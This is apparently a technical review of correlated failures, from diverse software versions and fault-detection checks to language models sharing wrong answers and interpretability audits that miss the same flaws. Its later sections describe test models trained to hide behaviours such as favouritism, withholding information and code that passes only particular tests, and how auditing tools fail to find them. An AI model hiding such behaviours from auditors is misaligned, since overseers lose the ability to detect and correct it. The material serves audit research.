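As with van der Meulen's contest programs, a high ratio here may mainly reflect how few programs were faulty, since about 96% of the commercial models' usable 3n+1 programs passed every test. Almeida and colleagues warn about one ratio of 2.9 million, where a weak AI program added almost nothing to a reliable human one. The human programs also date from before AI assistants were common, and programmers who now use them may make mistakes more like those of the models.

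A second program offers even less protection if its author copies definitions from the first. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes two programs that counted how many objects one satellite catalogue listed as still in orbit and another did not, or vice versa. Both gave 932 instead of about 220 because they used the same misread list of status codes. Rovai then showed the code to three language models and asked them to write an independent check. Of the 75 checks they wrote, 72 repeated the wrong count. Even when the prompt included the catalogue's own definitions, 29 out of 30 did. This is a single case, and the models had seen the faulty code, so their checks were less independent than separately developed programs would be. But developers who ask an AI system for a second check may well show it the original code too.

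### Shared wrong answers outside programming

Language models also make many of the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

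Some wrong options are tempting to everybody, so random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the answers of 36 other models to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair from 0, for the agreement expected by chance, to 1. They also measured how alike the models' ordinary writing was by compressing their texts together, since a compression program saves more space when two texts share patterns. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The least similar pairs therefore shared about half as much excess error, but still more than chance would produce. Similarity in the texts' meaning did not predict shared errors in the same way.

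Multiple-choice tests can also make models agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models, other than some models being more accurate overall, in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model.

Questions with numerical answers avoid this problem, and their errors are strongly correlated too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. If n estimates all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as informative as

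n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With r = 0.59, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further models could raise this above 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the typical correlation among human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

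When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although with 15 models some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The votes could not show which model was right.

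### What did changing the developer alter?

Using a different model made shared errors less common, but far from independent:

| What the researchers measured | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of faulty programs with identical failures (Ron and colleagues) | 65% (same agent) | 55% |
| Share of the ideal improvement achieved by a three-program vote (Nogueira and colleagues) | 27% (same model) | 44% |
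| Correlation between errors in estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 |

Replacing repeated attempts by one model with attempts by different models gave the clearest gains. Choosing those models from different developers added less. In the estimation study, models from the same family (related models from one developer) were not noticeably more alike than others. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a difference among 17 models that answer questions about images, with an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Even so, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Kim and colleagues estimated that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points in their larger set of models, where such agreement averaged 42%.

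It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the programming experiment, the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer a model chose, while the programming experiment measured which tests a program failed. The strongest models in that experiment may also have seemed distinctive partly because many of the others were weak.

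In one small fact-checking experiment, whether two models shared a developer was a poor predictor of whether they made similar mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested whether an auditor from another family would share fewer errors with the model it was checking. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The gain from combining models ranged from 3 percentage points, in the arrangement whose errors were most like those of the single judge it replaced, to 10 points, in the arrangement whose errors were least like the judge's. The useful difference came from pairing a model reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one, although six arrangements are too few to establish a general rule.

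## Do different checks on one program miss the same faults?

Developers also combine different checks to find faults in a single program. One person tests it, another reads the code and a tool analyses it, and each may find what the others overlook. The mathematics is almost the same as for several versions. Two checks miss the same fault more often than independence predicts if the faults that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Experiments on checks are somewhat more encouraging than those on versions, because different kinds of check often have trouble with different faults.

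### One alarm is enough

Only one check needs to find a fault in a program, because the results aren't put to a vote. If a code reader finds a fault that ten testers missed, the developer fixes it without asking the testers to agree. A set of checks therefore fails only in a joint miss, when every check misses the same fault.

Acting on one alarm gives better protection than voting. Bishop compares the two for programs that each have a probability q of being faulty, independently of the others. A pair that takes a safe action whenever either program calls for it is at risk only if both are faulty, which has probability q². A three-version vote is at risk with probability 3q² − 2q³, so the pair's risk can be as little as a third of the vote's, with one program fewer.

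Using more checks also produces more false alarms. If five checks each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound programs, independently, at least one will flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of sound programs. With ten checks the figure is 40%. Dependence between the checks helps here, because if they all raised false alarms on the same programs, the figure would stay at 5% however many checks there were.

Acting only when two checks agree can reduce false alarms, but it leaves many more faults in the program. If each check misses 20% of faults and both miss the same 4%, a developer who acts on either alarm leaves 4% of the faults in place, while one who waits for both leaves 36%.

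### The probability of a joint miss

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted the models of separately written versions to checks. They considered all the faults a program might contain, some more likely than others. Let mA(z) be the probability that check A misses fault z. The result can vary because another tester might choose other inputs, or another reader might be more attentive. The function mA corresponds to the difficulty function in the earlier models, but it is defined over faults instead of inputs.

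For any one fault, the model assumes that checks A and B succeed or fail separately, so both miss it with probability mA(z) × mB(z). Nobody knows in advance which faults are present, so the next step is to average over all of them, counting each in proportion to how likely it is to occur. With E[ ] for this average,

P(both miss) = E[mA mB] = E[mA]E[mB] + Cov(mA, mB).

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's result for forced diversity. The covariance is positive if the two checks tend to miss the same faults, and negative if A tends to miss the faults that B catches.

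When the same kind of check is applied twice, the covariance again becomes a variance, so assuming independence is too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find.

As an example, take a check that misses 80% of faults with probability 0.05 and the other 20% with probability 0.8. Its average miss rate is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Two separate applications of it both miss a fault with probability

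0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13,

whereas independence would give 0.2² = 0.04. Further applications bring less and less:

| Number of checks | Faults that all of them miss | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 4% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 3.4% | 0.0003% |

It takes eight checks to catch as many faults as two would if their misses were independent, because the first check catches most of the easy faults. Of the faults it misses, 80% are hard, so the second check misses 65% of them instead of 20%. Of the faults that both miss, more than 98% are hard, so the third check misses almost 79% of them.

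A second check of another kind can do much better even if its average miss rate is also 20%. What matters is how many of its hard faults are also hard for the first:

| Share of B's hard faults that are also hard for A | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 13% |
| Half | 7.4% |
| One in 5 | 4% |
| None | 1.75% |

If the checks were independent, the overlap would be one in five, because 20% of all faults are hard for A.

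The assumption that checks succeed or fail independently on a given fault is easy to violate. An automatic tool that always gives the same result on the same code will miss the same faults the second time, so running it twice in the example would leave 20% of the faults, not 13%. People can also influence each other's checks, as when a tester reads the code reader's report and skips the parts the reader approved. Littlewood and colleagues mention that railway signalling contractors did not keep checking and testing independent in practice, which was one reason for moving the research into a laboratory.

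### Finding many faults or finding the important ones

A check can find most of a program's faults yet barely improve its reliability. For example, a program might have ten faults, nine of which each cause a failure on 1 input in a million, while the tenth causes one on 1 input in 1,000. A check that finds only the nine small faults has found 90% of the faults, but removing them reduces the failure rate by less than 1%.

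Littlewood and colleagues therefore derived their results again, weighting each fault by the share of the program's failures that it causes. The formula has the same form, but the covariance can differ and may even change sign. Two checks might complement each other well on minor faults but both miss the same serious one. Testing with realistic inputs has an advantage by this measure, because the faults it finds most easily are those that would cause the most failures in use. Critics of such testing answer that a tester who has some idea where the faults are will find them faster by looking there.

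### How should a developer divide the effort?

The guarantee for forced diversity also holds for checks. If applying check A twice would be as good as applying check B twice, applying each once is at least as good. The advice to spread the effort evenly over the available kinds also holds for checks.

Two real checks will rarely be equally good, but a developer may be able to make them so, for instance by giving the testers more time. If they remain unequal, applying the better check twice may be worth more than applying each once.

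The model also offers a way to compare pairs. Littlewood and colleagues define the distance between two checks through the average squared difference in their miss probabilities:

E[(mA − mB)²] = E[mA²] + E[mB²] − 2E[mA mB].

The first two terms on the right are the joint miss rates for repeating A and for repeating B. If these are the same for every check being considered, the pair with the greatest distance also has the fewest joint misses. The distance compares results on actual faults, so two checks that seem very different as described can still have a small distance between them.

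### Two checks on railway signalling programs

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment that psychologists had run before the model existed. Earlier visits to signalling contractors had suggested that reading code and testing it tended to reveal different faults, but the work and the staff varied between sites, so the difference might have had other causes. The psychologists built computer simulations of both tasks and recruited 88 computer science students. All of them learned the basics of railway signalling, then half trained as code checkers and half as testers.

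Each student then examined two programs, each with eight planted faults copied from real ones seen at the contractors. Either method could in principle reveal every fault. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The proportion of checkers who missed a fault estimates mA for that fault, and the proportion of testers who missed it estimates mB.

The proportions varied widely. One fault escaped 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. Every checker found one of the faults in the first program. From these figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would survive various combinations:

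| Faults remaining after | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

One check of each kind beat two of the same kind in both programs, even though code checking was the better method on average. The covariance was slightly positive in the first program and negative in the second, where the combination did better than it would have if the two kinds of check missed faults independently.

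The negative covariance is weak evidence. Across all sixteen faults, the correlation between the two sets of miss rates is about −0.25, which could easily arise by chance with so few faults. The researchers had also chosen faults that both methods could detect. Real programs may contain faults that neither can detect, and both methods would always miss those. The advantage of mixing the methods over repeating one is better supported, since it appears in both programs and doesn't require a negative covariance.

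Mixing helped because the two methods had different weaknesses. Signalling engineers have to translate the permitted train movements on a track plan into machine-readable labels, and they often made mistakes in doing this and in checking one another's labels. Four of the sixteen planted faults involved such labels:

| Type of fault | Missed by code checkers | Missed by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Involving route labels | 70% | 29% |
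| Other | 33% | 55% |

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that someone reading the code had to apply the same confusing rule as its author, whereas a tester could see that a train went the wrong way. The model depends only on the miss rates, not on this explanation.

Grouping faults into types could make the model usable on a new program. A developer will rarely see the same fault in two real projects, but may be able to estimate how common each type is. Using only the four percentages in the last table and the proportions of the two types, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 18.8% of faults would survive one check of each kind, almost exactly the 18.9% obtained from the individual faults. This worked because, within each type, the faults that were harder for checkers were no harder than average for testers. Littlewood and colleagues were surprised by this and did not assume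 it would happen elsewhere.

The shortcut is less reliable for repeated checks because it ignores differences in difficulty between faults of the same type. Littlewood and colleagues considered a new program in which half of the faults involve route labels. The shortcut predicts that 19.2% of faults would remain after two tests and 19.4% after one check of each kind, which slightly favors two tests. But if faults of each type varied in difficulty as much as they did in the experiment, two tests would leave about 23%, and one check of each kind would leave clearly fewer.

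Littlewood and colleagues were struck by how much easier it is to estimate how often different checks miss the same fault than how often different program versions fail together. Researchers can plant known faults in one program and have many people examine it, instead of commissioning many programs.

### Which faults do different checks find?

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) studied self-checks in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. A self-check is code within a program that tests whether an intermediate result makes sense while the program is running. For example, a program that calculates an angle might check that the result lies between 0 and 180 degrees.

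Leveson and colleagues hired 24 graduate students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked separately, first designing self-checks from only the specification of the launch interceptor problem, and then adding self-checks to an existing program written to that specification. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared what the checks detected with what voting detected.

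The students differed greatly in their ability to write useful checks. Some checks could have detected an error but were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised false alarms. Checks based only on the specification did less well than those checks combined with ones written after reading the code.

Despite these weaknesses, the self-checks exposed faults that comparing 28 versions on a million random inputs had missed. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the self-checks' ability to examine intermediate values. A voter compares only final outputs, so it can't detect a wrong intermediate value if the rest of the calculation happens to hide it. Letting the voter compare intermediate values would require prescribing them for every version, which would reduce diversity as it did in the six-language study.

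This result also shows why a list of known faults can make a set of checks look better than it is. Until somebody wrote the self-checks, those faults did not count against any method, because no method had found them. A study of a program's natural faults cannot count the faults that every method in the study misses. Planting faults avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to plant.

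Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared five techniques on eight separately written versions of another program:

- self-checks, also called run-time assertions
- voting among versions
- testing based on what the program should do, supplemented by tests chosen to exercise its structure
- code reading by stepwise abstraction, in which a reader works out what each small piece of code does and builds up a description of the whole
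- static data-flow analysis, in which a tool traces where variables receive and use their values without running the program

The thesis *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance* compares the same five techniques. Its readers worked from code without comments. This removes one source of shared mistakes, because comments describe what the programmer believed the code did.

Littlewood and colleagues cite the 1991 experiment as confirming that different methods were best at finding different faults. Two faults from the Knight–Leveson programs illustrate why this is likely. One programmer forgot to assign a function's return value, which data-flow analysis can detect without running the program. Other programmers compared cosines instead of angles. Data-flow analysis would miss this fault because every variable received a value before the program used it, and the tool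 has no information about which quantity the specification required. A careful reader or a voter might notice the wrong comparison.

Such differences are good evidence for using several techniques, but they don't show that the techniques miss faults independently. Suppose two checks each find 60 faults out of 100, and 50 of these are the same. Each check finds 10 faults that the other misses, so using both helps, but 30 faults escape both. If the checks were independent and had the same success rates, only about 16 would escape both. To test for independence, researchers have to count the faults that both checks missed, and they can't get that number by comparing what each check found.

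### Two lines of evidence for one safety claim

Safety engineers use the same idea when they argue that a system is reliable enough. An operator might have to show that a reactor protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. One argument could rest on thousands of tests without a failure, and a second on a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. If one argument is unsound, the other may still support the claim.

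Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood analysed such "multi-legged" arguments in the early 2000s by treating doubt about an argument much as the earlier models treat a program's failure probability. Each line of argument shows little if its assumptions are false. The testing argument assumes that the procedure for judging outputs was correct and that the inputs were like those in real use, while the proof argument assumes that the formal specification was correct and the proof tool had no fault.

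Two arguments that are each 5% likely to be unsound would both be unsound with probability 0.25%, if their weaknesses were independent. But both usually depend on the specification, since the tester uses it to decide which outputs are right and the proof takes it as given. If 3 of the 5 percentage points come from doubt about the specification, each argument has an additional weakness of its own with a probability of about 2.1%. The probability that both are unsound is then

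0.03 + 0.97 × 0.021² ≈ 0.030.

The second argument has reduced the doubt from 5% to 3%, which is twelve times the doubt that would remain if the two arguments were independent. Further arguments that use the same specification could never reduce it below 3%. Checking the specification itself, for example by asking operators to review it against past incidents, would reduce the doubt more.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked through an example that combined an argument based on testing with one based on verification. Under plausible assumptions, adding the second argument reduced doubt about the safety claim to a third of its previous level. They also found that a second argument can reduce confidence in the claim even when its evidence is entirely favourable.

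This sounds impossible, but a simple invented case shows how it can happen. After successful tests, an assessor is 90% sure that a system is safe and that its specification is right. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that the specification leaves out a difficult case, in which case the system is unsafe and the tests passed because they left it out too. A proof attempt would succeed 70% of the time against the full specification, but 95% of the time against the simpler, incomplete one. If the proof succeeds, the probability that the system is safe becomes

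0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.87.

The success slightly strengthens the suspicion that the specification was too simple. Littlewood and Wright did not say how often this happens when real experts assess real systems. Their example does show that an assessor should ask how likely a favourable result would have been if the shared assumption were false.

### A second channel that may have no faults

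In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and John Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. They considered a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state alone. Channel A is a conventional, complex program that almost certainly has faults, and engineers can estimate its failure rate by testing. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults.

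Let pA be the probability that A fails on the next input, and pB the probability that B contains any fault. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = pA × pB.

For example, suppose A fails on 1 input in 1,000 and B has a 1-in-100 chance of containing a fault. In 99 out of 100 such projects, B would have no faults and the system could not fail. In the remaining one, B would at worst fail every time A does, on 1 input in 1,000. The overall failure probability is therefore at most 1 in 100,000.

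Hard inputs can make it wrong to multiply two failure rates, but they don't undermine this multiplication, because whether B contains a fault does not depend on the next input. Once A's failure rate is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next input. The bound already allows for the worst possible dependence, because it is calculated as if a faulty B fails whenever A does. Engineers therefore don't need to measure how often A and B fail together, which Butler and Finelli showed to be impractical when failures are extremely rare.

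Multiplication is exact in this way only if the engineers know pA and pB. If they have only estimates, the same discovery could raise both. Suppose the project is equally likely to have been run well or badly. If it was run well, pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000; if it was run badly, they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the average values gives about 2.8 in 100,000, but the average of the two products is 5 in 100,000.

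Littlewood and Rushby showed that, under fairly plausible assumptions, engineers can allow for this with one extra number. Let C be the probability that some shared misunderstanding has made both channels useless, and let PA and PB be the estimates for the two channels if that has not happened. A cautious bound on the failure probability is then

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

With PA at 1 in 1,000 and PB at 1 in 100, a C of 1 in 1,000 raises the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, so the second channel adds almost nothing. The engineers therefore need good reasons to believe that the two channels do not share a mistaken requirement. A proof that B meets its specification is not enough if the specification omits a dangerous situation that A also ignores.

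A long record without failures supports the claim that B may be free of faults, but a single failure disproves it, and engineers have to make the case again after a repair. They must also specify which kind of fault they mean, because a channel that always orders a shutdown when one is needed may still order unnecessary ones. Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to unnecessary actions because, on an aircraft, a monitor that wrongly disconnects a working system can cause an accident.

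A check can take the place of channel B if, when correctly designed, it finds every fault of a certain kind. An example is a tool that proves a program never divides by zero. If the tool is sound, it cannot approve a program that does. The probability that testing and the tool both miss such a fault is at most the testing's miss rate times the probability that the tool is unsound, provided that the testing is no worse when the tool is unsound. This bound applies only to division by zero. An interpretability method could fill this role only if there were a credible probability that it never misses a certain kind of flaw. A low miss rate would not be enough, because two methods with low miss rates can still miss the same flaws.

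## What could make different interpretability methods miss the same flaw?

Interpretability methods that work on different principles may still read the same activations, learn from the same examples or pass their results to the same language model. If one of these shared parts is inadequate, every method that relies on it may miss the same flaw, much as an ambiguous specification can mislead several programming teams working separately. Published audits document some of these shared causes, while others are inferences from how the methods work.

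### How the methods work

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labelled activations, but their features still need descriptions, which a language model often writes. Activation-to-text tools produce descriptions directly. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words without a question.

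Gradient attribution calculates how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. It follows influence through the network from input to output, whereas the other methods usually examine what the model represents at one layer.

Researchers also use two simpler methods. A logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's responses, for example to make them more honest.

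### The same activations

A flaw that appears only in certain situations may leave no trace in activations from other situations. Suppose a model writes insecure code only after a certain phrase, and none of the auditor's prompts contains it. A second method applied to the same activations may then miss the flaw too, and new prompts would help more than a new method.

Auditors sometimes run different tools on the same activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all used the same 50 prompts, and the first two also read the same layer.

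Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how each test model's activations differed from those of the original model, and used the same differences for both steering and the logit lens. They also tried a Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes in representation between layers. At the last layer there is nothing to correct, so the two lenses are the same method and give an auditor only one check there. This explains some of the similarity in their results.

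Gradient attribution uses more than one layer's activations, but it too runs on prompts that somebody chose.

### A concept as a direction

The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, so they mark a point in a space with many dimensions. A simple probe is based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers and flags an input if the sum is high enough. A sparse autoencoder treats each point as the sum of a few feature directions, and a steering vector is usually the difference between the average points for two sets of examples.

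These methods can all fail if a flaw depends on a combination. Suppose a model has two internal quantities, each either +1 or −1, and misbehaves when they are equal:

| | Second quantity +1 | Second quantity −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First quantity +1 | misbehaves | normal |
| First quantity −1 | normal | misbehaves |

The two misbehaving points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0). The two normal points do too, so a steering vector calculated from the difference between these averages would be zero. A simple probe could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A sparse autoencoder might learn a feature for each quantity, but neither would indicate the flaw.

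A more complex probe could find this flaw. An activation-to-text tool could too, because it doesn't have to treat concepts as directions. But it might never have learned this pattern. This shared cause is an inference from the mathematics, which doesn't show how often real flaws take this form.

### The same labelled examples

Researchers train a deception probe on examples they collect. If these are all blatant lies, the probe may not detect when a model misleads people by leaving things out. A steering vector made from the same examples could have the same gap.

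In AuditBench, one of the steering vectors came from five examples in the same collection of prompts that the other interpretability tools used. Sharing examples could make tools miss the same flaws, but this is only an inference. Sparse autoencoders and gradient attribution don't need labels for their calculations, so a gap in the labels doesn't affect them directly.

### The same test models

If the flaws in test models all show the same artificial signs, the methods that do well on these models may all miss flaws that lack those signs.

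Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 test models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, to choose the strength of the steering vectors and the thresholds for discarding noisy output from the sparse autoencoder and logit lens. All 12 had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the harsher kind, the interpretability tools made the audit slightly worse on average. Tuning the tools too closely to the 12 models could explain this, but harsher training may also make flaws harder to find with any tool.

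Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way a test model is trained affects whether interpretability methods can find its flaw. They used seven training methods to give 61 models one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Researchers usually make a test model by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. When the team instead worked the habit into a stage of the model's original training, it was often harder to find. It was generally far harder to find when a new model had learned it by imitating a test model's responses.

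Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a likely reason. Narrow training often leaves signs of the flaw in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated to it. For example, an auditor can sometimes discover a secret word that a test model is hiding just by looking for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. A natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, so no active concept looks out of place.

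Three tools had all been useful in earlier audits of test models, but none helped to explain natural behaviours. This is the best evidence that choosing methods by their results on test models can produce a set of methods that share a weakness.

### The same language model

If the same language model reads every tool's output, it can overlook a flaw even when a tool has found signs of it. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran every investigation and filtered the sparse autoencoder's output. One hidden behaviour was writing code that gave the right answers only for particular test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not identify the behaviour.

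Haiku made a similar mistake with Petri, an automated system that holds test conversations with a model and summarises them. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Haiku misread this as a tendency to flatter and agree with users.

Different readers can get different results from the same tool. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro made much worse predictions when given descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder, but the same tool made little difference to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Using several readers should therefore help, but only partly, because language models from different companies share many errors.

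### The same list of suspected flaws

In an audit, the list of suspected flaws serves as the common specification. Researchers have to choose a concept before training a probe, a question before using an activation oracle, and an output to explain before running gradient attribution. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without such a list, but it produces so many that researchers have to decide which to examine. All four kinds of method may therefore miss a flaw that nobody has thought of.

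The best evidence for this comes from Petri, which does not look inside the model. Its 106 standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. In AuditBench, Haiku questioned the test model about a third as often when it read Petri's summaries as when it did not. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, it identified in 37 of 64 runs that a model was withholding information to protect animals, compared with 60 of 64 using chat alone. We can only infer a similar effect on interpretability methods.

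An interpretability tool could overcome this problem by suggesting flaws that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 out of 10 attempts. The tool may have helped confirm these causes, but an auditor could have listed them without it.

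The table compares the four main kinds of method on all six points:

| Possible shared cause | Probes | Sparse autoencoders | Activation-to-text tools | Gradient attribution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same activations | Read them directly | Read them directly | Read them directly | Follows influence through the whole network | Sharing documented; effect on misses inferred |
| Concept as a direction | Assumed by simple probes | Assumed | Not required | Not required, but assumes small changes are informative | Inferred |
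| Same labelled examples | Essential | Not needed to learn features | Needed to train some tools | Not needed | Some sharing documented; effect on misses inferred |
| Same test models | Possible | Yes, in AuditBench | Yes, in AuditBench | Possible | Documented, with evidence of a common weakness |
| Same language model | Not needed for a score | Often describes the features and reads the results | Produces the descriptions and often reads them | Often reads the results | Documented |
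| Same list of suspected flaws | Determines what to train for | Guides which features to examine | Guides the questions | Determines which output to explain | Documented for Petri; inferred for these methods |

### Which hidden behaviours did several tools miss?

In each AuditBench run, Haiku could chat with the test model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of tool and test model had 16 runs. With chat alone, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

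The best tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58% without looking inside the test model. They used another language model to write many varied inputs, such as opening lines for the test model to continue.

Interpretability tools helped most when the test model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On these models, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five interpretability tools. The tools made almost no difference if the model had learned from example conversations instead. On models with the harsher training, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

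Activation oracles and one type of steering were the most useful of the five, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and logit lens added little. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported flaws they did not have, which misled Haiku.

These averages can't show whether the tools miss the same flaws, but Sheshadri and colleagues also report how each tool did on each test model. That is the information a comparison of misses requires. Four behaviours that they discuss in detail show how much the results can vary:

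| Hidden behaviour | Successes with chat alone | With interpretability tools | With other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation (one test model) | 1 of 16 | Sparse autoencoder 8 of 16; activation oracle 14 of 16 | Varied opening lines for the model's answers, or for plain text, 15 of 16 each |
| Only praise for Anthropic researchers (two test models) | Rare | None of the five helped | Making the model write the user's messages, 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 |
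| Agreeing with users who are wrong (four test models) | 17 of 64 | Not discussed individually | Petri 41 of 64 |
| Protecting animals by withholding information (four test models) | 60 of 64 | Not discussed individually | Petri 37 of 64 |

All five interpretability tools missed the model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed the favouritism almost every time. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which prompted Haiku to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

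The methods may have missed this favouritism because activations contain little sign of it unless the prompt mentions Anthropic. But scepticism about AI regulation also appears only in certain discussions, and two interpretability tools helped Haiku find it using the same 50 general prompts. Tuning could also explain the difference, because the researchers had tuned their tools on models with the regulation behaviour but not on models with the favouritism. Two behaviours are too few to decide between these explanations.

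Some test models were hard for nearly every tool. On the models that had learned from example conversations and received the harsher training, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. All of these results measure a tool and its reader, Haiku, together, so a miss may mean that Haiku overlooked evidence in the tool's output.

### Three tools and one transcript

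AuditBench used planted flaws, but Karvonen and colleagues built a system, CHIVE, to study behaviours that nobody had planted. It looks for odd responses in a model's conversations, edits the prompts, and measures whether each edit changes how often the behaviour occurs.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a short random-number function returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the number of responses with the mistake fell from 26 out of 30 to 1 out of 30.

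The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools could help another language model predict such results. The predictor read the original conversation and judged whether a certain edit would substantially change the behaviour. It could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The test had 1,294 proposed edits, of which 682 really did change the behaviour. The scores show how often the predictor would rate a randomly chosen edit that worked above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5:

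| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs did so for only 3 of 479 edits that worked.

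Average scores like these can't show whether the tools led to the same mistakes. But Karvonen and colleagues also report how often each tool changed Opus's answers, and in which direction. From those figures it is possible to calculate what happened on the 682 edits that worked:

| What Opus could use | Real effects missed | Transcript-only misses corrected | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 27% | | |
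| With activation oracle | 31% | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 37% | 2.9% | 13.1% |
| With sparse autoencoder | 34% | 3.1% | 9.9% |

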